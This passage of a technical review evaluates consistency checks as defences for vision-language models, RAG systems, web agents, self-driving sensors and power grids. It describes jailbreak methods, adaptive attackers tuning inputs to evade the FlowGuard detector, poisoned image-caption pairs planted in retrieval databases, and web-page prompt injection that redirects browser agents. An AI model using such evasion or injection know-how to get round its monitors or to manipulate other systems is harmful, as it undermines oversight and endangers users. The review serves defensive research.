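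In such a simplified case, even all four numbers together wouldn't be enough. They would be identical if the tokens were "yes" and "no" instead of "comply" and "refuse", with the same probabilities, because the formulas don't depend on what the tokens mean. For example, if the question is "Is there a horse in this kitchen?", the likely answer from the text alone is no, and a photograph of a horse in a kitchen changes it to yes. A real model spreads its probabilities over tens of thousands of tokens, which gives an attack more ways to leave a trace.

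To decide what is unusual, Yeon and colleagues calculated the four numbers for 10,000 clean pairs of a photograph and a question. They used an Isolation Forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random until each point stands alone. Outliers take fewer splits. With *L* for the average number of splits that isolate an input and *c* for the number expected in random data, the anomaly score is

$$s=2^{-L/c}$$

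FlowGuard flags inputs that score above 0.5. An input that takes half the expected number of splits scores 0.71. Each model needs its own forest, but the method needs no examples of attacks, and about 2,000 clean pairs gave nearly the same accuracy as 10,000.

### Results by attack and model

The table gives the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer, averaged over three collections of harmful requests. The first column of results is for LLaVA-1.5-7B without a defence, and the others are for five models with FlowGuard. "Llama 70B" is a language model that Yeon and colleagues connected to an image encoder.

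| Attack | What the attacker controls | LLaVA, no defence | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | Gemma-3 | Llama 70B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot | text | 56.7% | 13.6% | 13.9% | 13.2% | 12.2% | 15.5% |
| ArtPrompt | text | 51.9% | 9.1% | 9.4% | 8.9% | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| PAIR | text | 52.6% | 11.2% | 11.6% | 11.0% | 9.9% | 12.9% |
| FigStep | image | 83.6% | 7.3% | 7.6% | 7.1% | 6.1% | 7.8% |
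| VAJM | image | 51.6% | 6.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% | 5.0% | 7.1% |
| APGD | image | 56.7% | 6.7% | 6.9% | 6.5% | 5.3% | 7.4% |
| Universal Master Key | both | 95.0% | 8.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% | 8.1% | 10.7% |
| Colour cipher | both | 93.6% | 8.9% | 9.2% | 8.7% | 8.4% | 11.3% |
| Jailbreak in Pieces | both | 86.9% | 8.7% | 9.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% | 9.8% |

Yeon and colleagues summarise their results as a fall in attack success from over 90% to under 15%. But on LLaVA, only two of the nine attacks initially succeeded more than 90% of the time, and the success rate of many-shot attacks on GPT-4.1-mini stayed slightly above 15%. The results are still strong, and similar across models of very different sizes. FlowGuard also lost little accuracy on GPT-4.1-mini from having only the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, which are all the developer reveals.

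FlowGuard added about 1.3 seconds per input, compared with 4.5 for MirrorCheck and 8.5 for CIDER. MirrorCheck and CIDER each let through between 20% and 28% of the attacks that used text and image together. The comparison with MirrorCheck isn't entirely fair, because Yeon and colleagues ran it with a single CLIP encoder from the same family as LLaVA's own, which MirrorCheck's designers warn against.

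It's less clear that FlowGuard detects inconsistency between text and image. It performed best on plain harmful requests with no jailbreak, where text and image need not conflict, with an area under the ROC curve of about 97%. The detector learned from short questions about photographs, so it may be flagging any input that leads the model to begin its response differently, including with a refusal. But it doesn't simply react to sensitive subjects. On MOSSBench, a set of harmless questions that often trigger needless refusals, FlowGuard lowered accuracy only from 82.1% to 79.5%, while Llama Guard 4, a model that classifies requests as safe or unsafe, lowered it to 74.8%.

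Across three benchmarks of harmless questions, accuracy fell by an average of 2.4 points. FlowGuard wrongly flagged 2.4% of clean inputs, so if one input in 1,000 were an attack, fewer than 4% of its alarms would be real. A stricter threshold, which Yeon and colleagues tested but didn't adopt, looks better suited to rare attacks. It wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean inputs and let 14.8% of attacks succeed on average, compared with 8.2% for the default. I calculate roughly that it stopped nearly 80% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, so about 44% of its alarms would be real at the same attack rate. The threshold was set using ordinary photographs, so the false alarm rate could be higher on unusual ones.

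A defender can also put the question to a model directly. In *DefenSee*, Wang, Fok and Thing (2025) extract any writing from the image, describe the image's main parts in words and give all this to the model with the user's text. They report an attack success rate below 1.7% on MiniGPT-4. They call the last step a cross-modal consistency check, but in it they ask the model whether the request could lead to a harmful answer. The image and text of a harmful request can be consistent with each other, so this step is closer to a safety classifier that has a good description of the image.

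### Attackers who imitate normal inputs

Yeon and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew how FlowGuard worked and had full access to the model. The attacker tried to get a harmful answer while keeping the four numbers close to the clean average. A weight *λ* controlled how much the search favoured closeness to that average. The success rates in the table were measured before FlowGuard blocked anything.

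| *λ* | Attack success | Average anomaly score | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.5% | 0.82 | 96.2% |
| 0.1 | 88.2% | 0.76 | 91.8% |
| 1 | 42.1% | 0.61 | 78.1% |
| 10 | 6.8% | 0.48 | 51.8% |

They conclude that an attack can be stealthy or successful but not both, because no setting combined a success rate above 50% with a normal average score. That standard favours the defence, because an attacker doesn't need half of all attempts to work, and some inputs will score well below the average.

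The row for *λ* = 1 is the most worrying. Its area under the ROC curve is 78.1%. If the curve has its usual rounded shape, a threshold that flags 2.4% of clean inputs would catch at most about 59% of attacks, so at least about 41% would pass. If passing the check and succeeding are unrelated, at least 17% of all attempts would do both, about twice the average for attackers who ignored the check. The true figure could be lower if successful attempts are easier to detect than failed ones.

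The attack was also weaker than it could have been. It minimised the distance to the clean average, a stand-in for the anomaly score, even though it only needed to reach the edge of the normal range. Yeon and colleagues tried no values of *λ* between 1 and 10, where the balance might suit the attacker better.

Yeon and colleagues acknowledge that agreement can be high in a cooperative attack, where text and image push the model towards the same answer. In a separate experiment, they tested whether FlowGuard would miss such attacks. For 200 harmful requests, they optimised added text and a change to the image separately, both to make the model begin its answer with the same compliant phrase, and then combined them. Without a defence, 86.4% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 11.2% with FlowGuard.

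The attack was detectable from the model's uncertainty. *S* averaged −0.31, compared with +0.42 for the matching clean inputs, so the model was less certain with both inputs than with each alone. Both inputs favoured the same first token, but they produced different probabilities for the rest of the vocabulary. This is good evidence that the measure works against attackers who align only the top token. But this attacker did not try to evade FlowGuard, and the attacker who did had no special method for coordinating the two inputs. None of these experiments tested an attack that combined evasion with coordination.

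An attacker might also delay the harmful part of an answer. Measuring the first three tokens caught 2.1% of the attacks that the one-token version missed, but tripled the added time to 3.9 seconds.

FlowGuard's tests cover attempts to get harmful answers, but not attacks that make a model describe a tank as an ambulance. The method seems poorly suited to those attacks because the conclusions it compares both depend on the same altered image. If someone asks "What is this?", the model concludes "an ambulance" both from the image alone and from the image and question together.

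### Comparing altered copies of one image

To detect such a mistake with the image alone, a defender can compare the model's conclusions from several altered copies. In Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026), *VALD*, the defence does this in stages so that most clean images skip the expensive part:

1. It makes ten copies of the image by cropping, blurring, compressing or masking some of the pixels, and embeds them with the model's own image encoder. If the copies are on average similar enough to the original, the model answers as usual.
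2. Otherwise, the model describes the original and all ten copies. If the eleven descriptions are close enough in meaning, the system returns the original one.
3. If they aren't, a language model combines them into a single description. It keeps what most of them mention and drops what only one or two do.

The language model in the last step never receives the image, only the descriptions.

Kadvil and colleagues set the first threshold so that about 95% of clean images passed. They tested three models against three attacks that make a model describe something that isn't there. The detector caught between 91.2% and 99.9% of attacked images and passed between 93% and 96% of clean ones. Most of the attacked images it missed had barely changed the description.

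The system also recovered most of the correct description. LLaVA's descriptions of clean images averaged 0.722 on a measure of how similar they were in meaning to descriptions written by a person. One attack lowered this average to 0.268, and the defence restored it to 0.716.

When 5% of images were attacks, about 57% of the alarms were real. If one image in 1,000 were an attack, roughly 2% would be. As with odd-one-out fusion, a false alarm does little harm, because the system still returns a description. On clean images, running every stage gave descriptions at least as good as the originals.

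LLaVA takes 1.8 seconds to describe an image, 1.9 with the first check and 22.9 with the full process. The average was 3.8 seconds when 5% of images were attacks and 12.8 when half were. Kadvil and colleagues call the overhead minimal even with many attacks, which is hard to reconcile with the sevenfold increase when half the images are attacks. SmoothVLM, an older method that processes every image in full, took 52.7 seconds.

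The choice of alterations matters because all the copies come from an image the attacker controls. One of the three attacks had used cropping while preparing the image, so that the attack would still work after the defender cropped it. A defence that relied only on cropping scored 0.359 against this attack, no better than the 0.360 without any defence. Blurring alone scored 0.707 and the full mixture 0.673. The mixture is safer when the defender doesn't know which attack to expect, but Kadvil and colleagues didn't test an attacker who prepared for all four alterations. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that such an attack could work, because their illusions resisted several alterations even though they had been adapted only to JPEG compression.

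The model can also make the same mistake on several copies. Kadvil and colleagues describe a photograph of two parked motorcycles with heavy noise added. Most of the model's descriptions of the altered copies included a third motorcycle, and so did the final description. The language model's written explanation attributed the descriptions that mentioned two motorcycles to cropping.

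## Attackers who control several inputs at once

The altered copies that VALD compares can share an error because they all come from one image. Separate inputs can share an error too, if one attacker controls them. Suppose a check gives two inputs *a* and *b* a score *S* and passes them when the score is at least *τ*. With *a*′ and *b*′ for the attacker's false versions, passing the check requires

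$$S(a',b)\ge\tau\quad\text{(one channel)},\qquad S(a',b')\ge\tau\quad\text{(both channels)}$$

The second condition is usually easier to meet, because the false content no longer has to fit anything true. But the attacker needs access to both channels, and sometimes has to make the false content appear in both at the same time and place. On a road, that could take two pieces of equipment aimed at a moving car, while online it may only take a new caption.

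### One object that two sensors miss

Self-driving cars combine cameras with LiDAR partly for safety. The core assumption, according to Guesmi and Shafique's *Navigating Threats* (2024), is that at least one sensor will usually provide reliable information. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) challenged this assumption in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* by changing the shape of objects such as a traffic cone. A sticker changes how a cone looks to a camera but hardly affects LiDAR, which measures shape, while a change in shape affects both. They computed shapes that made the car's software miss the object in both kinds of data, then 3D-printed them. The cone looked slightly worn or broken.

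The attacker in this case has full knowledge of the car's perception software and controls one object on the road, a cone. The sensors work normally and nobody tampers with their data. The software would detect no cone in either the camera image or the LiDAR points, so a check that compares the two results would find that they agree.

Cao and colleagues tested the objects on the fusion software in Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI, two open-source driving systems. The table gives their main results.

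| Test | Kind of test | Sensors fooled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three types of object, each in 100 recorded driving scenes | digital | camera and LiDAR | missed in over 91% of cases |
| Printed object, LiDAR mounted on a vehicle | physical | LiDAR only | missed in 107 of 108 frames |
| Printed object in a miniature scene | physical | camera and LiDAR | missed at 85–90% of 20 positions |
| Apollo driving towards the cone | simulated | camera and LiDAR | collision in all 100 runs |

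With a normal cone, the simulated car never crashed.

The physical evidence that attackers can fool both sensors together comes from the miniature scene. If the software missed the object at 17 or 18 of 20 positions, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 60% to nearly 100%. Knowing the fusion algorithm also helps attackers, but objects designed for one algorithm still fooled others about 75% of the time on average.

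This attack needs little coordination. Cao and colleagues point out that separate attacks on the camera and the LiDAR would cost more and need precise synchronisation, whereas here the attacker only has to place a cone in the road. Because both sensors observe the same object, one change to it can make both fail. Adding a third sensor doesn't necessarily solve this. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, cites objects that interfere with camera, LiDAR and radar at once.

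### A false object in both camera and LiDAR data

An attacker can also try to make a car detect something that isn't there, so that it brakes suddenly. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, consider an attacker near the road with an infrared projector to fool the camera and a device that injects false LiDAR signals. They tested the attack digitally, without building either device, by inserting cars and pedestrians from recorded scenes into the images and LiDAR points of 400 other scenes, 20 to 40 metres ahead of the car. The test assumed that the equipment would produce sensor data as good as the data from real objects.

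The car's software detected the false object in 342 of the 400 scenes (85.5%). The rate was 88% for vehicles and 83% for pedestrians. A detection counted if its class and location were correct and its confidence was above 0.5.

These figures are weak evidence that agreement between the sensors fooled the software. The detector, PointPillars, looks for objects in LiDAR points. In the system that Khan and Hasan describe, each point also carries information from the matching part of the image. But they report no test with false LiDAR points and an unaltered image, so the points alone might have fooled the detector just as often. In one caption, they attribute a false pedestrian to the injected points without mentioning a change to the image.

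The confidence scores are also less alarming than Khan and Hasan suggest. The median for detected false pedestrians was 0.56, so about half of them scored between the cutoff of 0.5 and 0.56. Raising the cutoff to 0.56 would have lowered the attack's success rate for pedestrians from 83% to about 42%, but the software would probably also have missed some real pedestrians.

The system they tested merges the two kinds of data before looking for objects, so it never compares separate conclusions. Other systems detect objects in each sensor's data first and then match them. With *b*_L for a box around an object in the LiDAR data and *b*_C for one in the camera image, such a system accepts a match when

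$$\text{IoU}\bigl(\text{Proj}(b_L),\,b_C\bigr)>\tau$$

Proj converts the three-dimensional LiDAR box into a two-dimensional box in the image. IoU (intersection over union) is the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. An attacker who controls both sensors' data can satisfy this rule by putting the false object in the same place in both.

An attacker who controls only one input, such as the LiDAR, can still create false agreement if the comparison ignores whatever the attacker changed. Converting the LiDAR box into a flat one discards its distance, so false points in front of or behind a real car can still line up with the camera's view of that car. The camera correctly shows a car, but the system may place it at the wrong distance. Hallyburton and colleagues described this as a frustum attack in 2022.

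### Timing and aim on the road

A real version of Khan and Hasan's attack would face obstacles that their test left out. The false signals for the two sensors have to reach the system in the same cycle. The LiDAR used for their recorded scenes completes one sweep about every 100 milliseconds, and a car travelling at 50 km/h moves about 1.4 metres in that time. The attacker also has to keep both devices aimed as the car approaches. At 30 metres, a pedestrian half a metre wide takes up only about one degree of the view, so an aiming error of one degree would put the false image next to the false points.

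According to Khan and Hasan, the attacker also needs a clear line of sight and has to estimate how the victim's camera and LiDAR are positioned relative to each other. Strong sunlight weakens the infrared projection. Guesmi and Shafique add that some newer LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable fingerprint, which should make false signals harder to pass off as reflections. These features wouldn't help against the altered traffic cone, because its reflections are genuine.

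A car can make the attack harder still by waiting for an object to appear in several scans. If each scan were an independent attempt with an 85.5% chance of success, a false object would appear in five successive scans only 46% of the time. But the attempts are unlikely to be independent, since an object that fools the software once will often fool it again a moment later. Waiting would also delay braking for real pedestrians.

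On this evidence, the printed object looks like the more practical threat. Khan and colleagues found that few studies attack sensor fusion and that real-world testing is limited. They simulated a combined infrared and LiDAR attack, but two of the three researchers also wrote *Cross-Modal Phantom*, so the simulation isn't independent confirmation.

### Pictures and captions changed to match

A forger who posts a news item supplies both the picture and the caption, and can take as long as needed to make them match. Shen and Wang built the SAMM dataset to represent this kind of forgery, with about 111,000 genuine news items and 149,000 altered ones. In some altered items, one celebrity's face replaces another's and the caption uses the new name. In others, the caption matches a changed facial expression, so that a smiling minister becomes a sad one in both picture and text. Because the picture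 and caption agree, a consistency check has no mismatch between them to detect.

Some earlier detectors depend heavily on how image and text fit together. *ASAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), for instance, describes accurate alignment between the two as vital for detecting manipulation. Shen and Wang tested several other methods on SAMM. HAMMER was developed by the researchers who built DGM4, a widely used collection in which altered images and captions often don't match. RamDG is Shen and Wang's own detector.

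| Detector | Trained on SAMM | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | no | 55.1% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | no | 60.4% |
| Seed1.5-VL | no | 64.1% |
| ViLT | yes | 88.8% |
| HAMMER | yes | 92.4% |
| RamDG without outside knowledge | yes | 91.0% |
| RamDG | yes | 94.7% |

About 57% of the items in SAMM are fake. If the test items have the same mix, a detector that labeled everything fake would score about 57%, which is higher than Qwen2.5-VL's score.

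Shen and Wang say that earlier methods fail on coordinated fakes, but HAMMER did well after training on such fakes. To support their claim, they would need to test HAMMER after training it only on mismatched fakes, and their results don't include that test. The retrained HAMMER was good at locating the altered area, so it may rely on traces of editing. If it does, its accuracy could fall on pictures altered with programs other than the two face-swapping and two expression-changing programs used for SAMM.

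RamDG also looks up facts about the people named in the caption. Knowing that Lionel Messi is a footballer, for example, is a reason to doubt a report that he won the Nobel Prize in Literature. Without these facts, RamDG did slightly worse than HAMMER. But when Shen and Wang tested the full version on people who weren't in its training data, without giving it facts about them, it still scored 94.1%. Training with the facts may therefore have helped more than looking them up.

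Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coherence Trap*, built an even larger collection, with 441,423 items. A vision-language model wrote many of the false captions to suit the pictures. The researchers argue that looking for a mismatch is ineffective here because the pictures and captions already fit. Their detector, which looks for signs of manipulation, averaged 88.2% accuracy across different news sources but only 74.5% on DGM4. The coordinated fakes were apparently easier for this detector.

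The size of the edits may explain the difference, since how hard a fake is to detect depends on more than whether its caption fits. The new collection favours large faces, while *Fact or Fake?* describes many of DGM4's edits as tiny or subtle. The paper found that the best of several image-only detectors had an F1 score of just 0.49 on DGM4.

A forger can also leave the photograph unedited and write a false caption that fits it. *The Coherence Trap* includes fakes of this kind. They take almost no effort to make, and the picture contains no traces of editing. Video and sound generated together pose a similar problem for consistency checks.

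### Matching pairs planted in a database

Some AI systems search a database before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In a multimodal version, the database may contain pictures with captions. The system finds the pairs that seem most relevant to a question and gives them to a vision-language model. If anyone can add to the database, an attacker can supply both the picture and the caption.

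In *MM-PoisonRAG*, Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested this digitally by adding one false image-caption pair for each question. In their example, someone asks what colour dress the singer Jennie wore to the 2023 Met Gala. The true answer is black, but the attacker adds a caption describing a white dress and a generated picture that matches it. The attacker can't change or remove genuine entries.

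In the basic version, the attacker had no access to any of the system's models. In a stronger version, the attacker had full access to the retriever, the part that finds relevant pairs, and adjusted the picture so that the retriever would rank it highly. Each row of the table gives the range of results over six set-ups. The system read one pair before answering a MultimodalQA question and two for a WebQA question.

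| Question set | Attacker's access | False pair reached the model | Model gave the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultimodalQA | none | 36–69% | 22–46% |
| MultimodalQA | retriever | 52–89% | 38–57% |
| WebQA | none | 58–69% | 15–20% |
| WebQA | retriever | 90–100% | 19–23% |

On WebQA, the false pair nearly always reached the model when the attacker had access to the retriever, yet the model gave the attacker's answer less than a quarter of the time. Ha and colleagues attribute this to the second pair, which was often genuine and gave the model a chance to recover. Their explanation is encouraging for systems that read several sources, but the two sets of questions differ in other ways, including how Ha and colleagues scored the answers, and the system answered only 21% to 26% of the WebQA questions correctly even before the attack.

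They also tested a consistency check that used CLIP to compare each picture with its caption and flagged pairs with low similarity. At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean pairs, it caught none of the false ones, which is worse than flagging 5% of pairs at random. The false pairs probably matched better than many genuine ones, because a model had generated each picture to suit its caption. A second detector, which looked for odd wording and signs of changes to the image, caught between 3% and 10% of the false pairs.

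The check also missed a cruder attack, in which a single picture, unrelated to any of the questions, disrupted the answers to all of them. The attacker started with random noise and adjusted it until its embedding lay close to those of text, much as in the adversarial illusions described earlier. A person would see that the picture didn't fit its caption, and an unrelated encoder might detect the mismatch too. A better encoder wouldn't help with the white dress picture, because that picture matches its caption.

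### The price of a matching pair

Making the picture and text in a false pair match can slightly lower an attack's success rate. In *Poisoned-MRAG*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared matching and mismatched false pairs in a digital test. The attacker wanted a chosen wrong answer to a question about a picture, such as "Buckingham Palace" for a photograph of the White House, and added five pairs to a database of 481,782 (about 0.001%). When Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the questions, the attack succeeded 98% of the time with mismatched pairs and 94% with matching ones.

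The loss of four points is small, but matching pairs required full knowledge of the retriever, whereas an attacker could make mismatched pairs without knowing anything about the system. Rewording the text lowered the success rate of matching pairs but hardly affected mismatched ones, and a data-cleaning method worked against matching pairs but had limited effect on mismatched ones. Removing duplicates, however, weakened only the mismatched pairs.

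A consistency check could therefore be useful even though it can't detect a matching pair. If it reliably blocked mismatched pairs, attackers would have to use matching ones, which other defences handle better. Liu and colleagues did not include such a check among their four defences, so this benefit is untested. In Ha and colleagues' basic attack, an attacker without access to the system could still make matching pairs, though with a lower success rate. The two studies used different databases and kinds of question, so their success rates aren't directly comparable.

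Liu and colleagues also tried changing how the system retrieves information, for example by searching for pictures and text separately and merging the results. This lowered the attack's success rate but made the system less useful.

### Web pages as a single source

An AI agent that uses a web browser may receive both a screenshot of a page and its HTML. The browser produces the screenshot from the HTML, so whoever writes the HTML controls both inputs and can make them agree without special timing or equipment.

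In *EnvInjection* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025), the attacker changes a page's source code to alter the pixels in the screenshot, in order to make the agent take an action the attacker chose. The agents act on screenshots, so the attacker controls everything they see of the page. Comparing the screenshot with the code would not give the agent an independent check, because the attacker has altered both.

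The code can still contain information missing from the screenshot. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes attack pages whose code specifies a destination that doesn't appear in the screenshot. The visible request may look legitimate, and a defence that uses only the screenshot can't determine where the agent is about to go or send information. The benchmark covers ten defences for agents that rely on the screen and eleven for agents that use both screenshots and HTML.

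That is a good reason to inspect the code, but a difference between code and screenshot isn't suspicious in itself. Ordinary links show a few words instead of a full address, and many legitimate pages contain menus that stay hidden until clicked. A check that flagged every difference would raise constant false alarms, while one that looked for contradictions could miss a malicious link with a plausible label and address.

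A contributor to a web page may control only part of it. Someone who reviews a kettle on a shopping site can choose the review's text and perhaps its photograph, but not the shop's description or the site's code. The reviewer's text and photograph may agree with each other but contradict the shop's description. For a consistency check, who supplied each item therefore matters more than whether it is a picture, text or code.

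### Harm that arises from the combination

All the attacks so far use misleading content to influence what a system concludes or does. A harmful request can also combine a picture and a sentence, neither of which is misleading. Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a hospital's fire-alarm panel and asks, "How do I switch this off without anyone noticing?" Either input could be part of a harmless request, such as the same question about a television or a question about what the photograph shows, but the combination is a request for help with sabotage.

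An attacker who controls both inputs can make them match, which leaves a consistency check with nothing to detect. If the word "this" in a request refers to the panel in the accompanying photograph, for example, the text and image match. Changing the check's threshold doesn't help, because harmful and harmless requests can match their pictures equally well. FlowGuard's measure of agreement did worse than guessing on a dataset of this kind.

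An attacker can also divide one instruction into pieces that make little sense separately. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (2025) proposes tests that split an instruction among text, images and sound.

Splitting a request has a drawback for the attacker too, because the model has to combine the parts correctly. A model that can't recognise the alarm panel can't give useful instructions for disabling it. This protection is likely to weaken as models get better at interpreting pictures. A defence has to interpret the combined request at least as well as the model does, and then judge whether answering it would cause harm.

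## How many inputs must be trustworthy

An attacker who controls every input can make them all agree, so a consistency check needs some inputs that the attacker can't control. Research on power grids, where the mathematics is simpler than for pictures and text, shows how many such inputs a check needs.

### Errors that leave no trace

The control centre of a power grid uses meter readings to estimate quantities such as the voltage angle at each junction. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, write the relation as

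$$z=Hx+e$$

Here *z* is the list of *m* readings, *x* the list of *n* unknown quantities and *e* the small errors of the meters. The matrix *H* describes how the quantities produce the readings, given the layout of the grid and the properties of its lines. There are usually more readings than unknowns, so the readings can contradict each other. The control centre finds the estimate *x̂* that fits them best, works out what the meters should then have read, and raises an alarm if the difference is too large:

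$$\lVert z-H\hat x\rVert>\tau$$

The quantity on the left is the residual. Suppose an attacker adds false amounts *a* to the readings, and *a* = *Hc* for some list of numbers *c*. The false readings are then the ones the grid would have produced if its true state had been *x* + *c*. The best estimate moves from *x̂* to *x̂* + *c*, and the residual becomes

$$\lVert (z+Hc)-H(\hat x+c)\rVert=\lVert z-H\hat x\rVert$$

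If the original readings passed, the false ones pass too, however large *c* is. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the attack doesn't change the residual.

For example, suppose three meters measure the same quantity. If the control centre trusts them equally, its best estimate is their average. In the table, the true value is 10 and the attacker adds 5 to one, two or all three readings.

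| Readings | Estimate | Reading minus estimate | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 15, 10, 10 | 11.67 | 3.33, −1.67, −1.67 | 4.08 |
| 15, 15, 10 | 13.33 | 1.67, 1.67, −3.33 | 4.08 |
| 15, 15, 15 | 15 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

With one false reading, the check raises an alarm and the false reading is furthest from the estimate. With two, the residual is the same, but the correct reading is now the furthest. A traditional remedy is to discard the meter that fits worst and test again, which here would remove the only correct reading and leave two that agree on 15. Power engineers already knew that related errors could make a good meter look like the worst one, and they developed better ways to identify the faulty meters. But as Liu and colleagues point out, those methods still use the residual to detect errors, so none of them would raise an alarm in the last row.

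Real meters are never exact, so the threshold has to allow some disagreement, and an attacker can use that allowance. If the three-meter check tolerates a residual of 1, adding 1.2 to one reading gives a residual of 0.98 and moves the estimate by 0.4 without triggering an alarm.

Liu and colleagues prove that an attacker who controls more than *m* − *n* of the *m* meters can always construct an undetectable error. The defender therefore needs at least *n* trustworthy meters, one for each unknown quantity, to rule such errors out. The example has one unknown, so one trustworthy meter is enough.

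In a real grid, *n* honest meters may not be enough, because each reading depends on only a few of the unknowns. Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on a standard test grid with 300 junctions and 1,122 meters. In most cases, an attacker who controlled 10 well-chosen meters could shift one chosen quantity by a chosen amount. The 1,100 or so honest meters did not expose the attack because the false change, had it been real, would not have affected their readings. Detection therefore depends on how many trustworthy meters respond to the quantity the attacker falsifies.

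The attack is hard to carry out because the attacker has to alter readings from meters that are often behind fences. The attacker also has to know *H*, which changes with maintenance and breakdowns and which normally only the control centre has. The simulations also used a simplified, linear model of the grid, and an experienced operator might notice something odd.

### Detecting an error and correcting it

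Suppose several channels measure the same quantity without noise. One trustworthy channel is enough to detect an attack, because any false value will differ from its reading. Correcting the error requires a trustworthy majority. If two of four channels read 10 and the other two read 15, the readings alone don't show which pair is right. A trustworthy minority could still be enough if the false readings differed from one another, but an attacker who controls those channels will make them match.

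| Channels | False channels a check can always detect | False channels it can always correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, prove a more general version for systems that change over time. Let *A* describe how the system's state changes from one step to the next, and *C* how the sensors respond to it. Let *z* now stand for the difference between two possible starting states, and supp for the set of sensors whose readings would differ. After *T* steps, it is possible to recover the true state despite *q* attacked sensors exactly when

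$$\bigl|\text{supp}(Cz)\cup\text{supp}(CAz)\cup\dots\cup\text{supp}(CA^{T-1}z)\bigr|>2q\quad\text{for every }z\neq 0$$

Any two different states must produce different readings on more than 2*q* sensors at some time. If two states differed on only 2*q* sensors, an attacker who controlled *q* of them could make those report the wrong state. The readings would then be the same whichever state was true, with *q* sensors matching each. Since 2*q* must be smaller than the total number of sensors, the attacker must control fewer than half of them.

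Taking readings over time can help because a sensor that can't distinguish two states now may do so later. Two cars at the same spot with different speeds look identical to a position sensor at first, but not a second later. The position sensor then provides another check on the speedometer. But after as many time steps as the state has variables, further readings can't raise the number of attacked sensors that the system can tolerate.

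The way a system combines its channels also matters. Finding the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the data can take impractically long, so Fawzi and colleagues also study a faster method that minimises the sum of the absolute differences instead of the sum of their squares. For the three meters, this gives the median, so readings of 15, 10 and 10 give an estimate of 10, where the average gave 11.67. Readings of 15, 15 and 10 give 15, as the majority rule predicts.

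These results assume that the sensors have no noise, that the defender knows exactly how the system behaves, and that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout.

### How far the rule applies to pictures and text

Comparing two inputs, such as an image and its caption, can reveal a conflict but can't show which one is false. If a photograph shows a dry street and the caption describes a flood, someone may have swapped the photograph or invented the flood. Odd-one-out fusion can identify the false input only because it has at least three inputs and assumes that one is false. Yang and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that separate physical sensors rarely fail together, but the altered traffic cone made a camera and a LiDAR fail at once.

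The comparison with meters is loose because three meters on one wire measure the same thing, while modalities overlap only partly. A car may have a camera, LiDAR and radar, but only the camera can read the colour of a traffic light, so the other sensors cannot contradict a false green light. A news photograph may confirm that a street flooded but contain no evidence of the date. The defender therefore has to count trustworthy channels separately for each fact that matters.

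A learned check also makes mistakes, so it will do worse than the counting rule, which assumes a perfect check. Noiseless meters that agree have a residual of zero, whereas the similarity score between a photograph and its true caption varies from pair to pair. One trustworthy input guarantees detection only if the check recognises the conflict, and adversarial illusions, which leave the text untouched, show that it can fail to do so.

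The attacker's task may be easier too. Few people know the current layout of a power grid, but someone who wants a matching picture and caption doesn't have to learn any secret equivalent of *H*, because everyone knows roughly what a picture of a white dress looks like.

An image rebuilt from a caption is not another independent channel, because the caption and the rebuilt image both derive from the original photograph. If someone staged the photograph, all three will agree on the false scene. Comparing them tests how well the model captioned the photograph but can't show whether the scene was real.

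### A guarantee when every modality may be altered

Counting whole channels is too pessimistic if the attacker can reach every modality but can change only a small part of each. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, prove a guarantee for this case. Their method divides each modality into elements, such as video frames or pixels, and works as follows:

1. It picks a few elements at random from each modality. For recognising emotions in video, it uses 5 of 108 image frames and 1,000 of 79,380 audio frames, which are very short slices of sound.
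2. A model gives an answer from this sample alone.
3. The method repeats this 100 times and returns the most common answer.

Suppose an attacker replaces eight elements in each modality with anything at all. Write *n*ᵢ for the number of elements in modality *i*, *k*ᵢ for the number sampled and *r*ᵢ for the number altered. The probability that a sample contains no altered element is

$$\rho=\prod_i\binom{n_i-r_i}{k_i}\bigg/\binom{n_i}{k_i}$$

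In this case it is about 0.68 for the images times 0.90 for the sound, or 0.61. The attack can't affect the model's answer on those samples. At worst, it changes the answer on the remaining 39%, which takes 39 percentage points from the leading answer and gives them to the runner-up. With *p*_A and *p*_B for the shares of the two answers before the attack, the leading answer stays in front if

$$p_A-p_B\ge 2(1-\rho)$$

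The theorem in *MMCert* reduces to this, apart from tiny rounding terms, when the attacker alters elements without adding or deleting any. Here the lead must be at least 78 points. Because 100 samples give only an estimate of the two shares, Wang and colleagues use a cautious lower limit for *p*_A and a cautious upper limit for *p*_B.

On RAVDESS, a collection of clips in which actors express emotions, the method guaranteed the correct answer for more than 40% of the clips when an attacker altered eight frames in each modality. An older method, which samples from all the elements as one pool, guaranteed none. With ten altered frames in each modality, the new method guaranteed none either. It guaranteed more than 40% when the attacker could only add ten elements to each modality, and more than 60% when the attacker could only delete ten from each.

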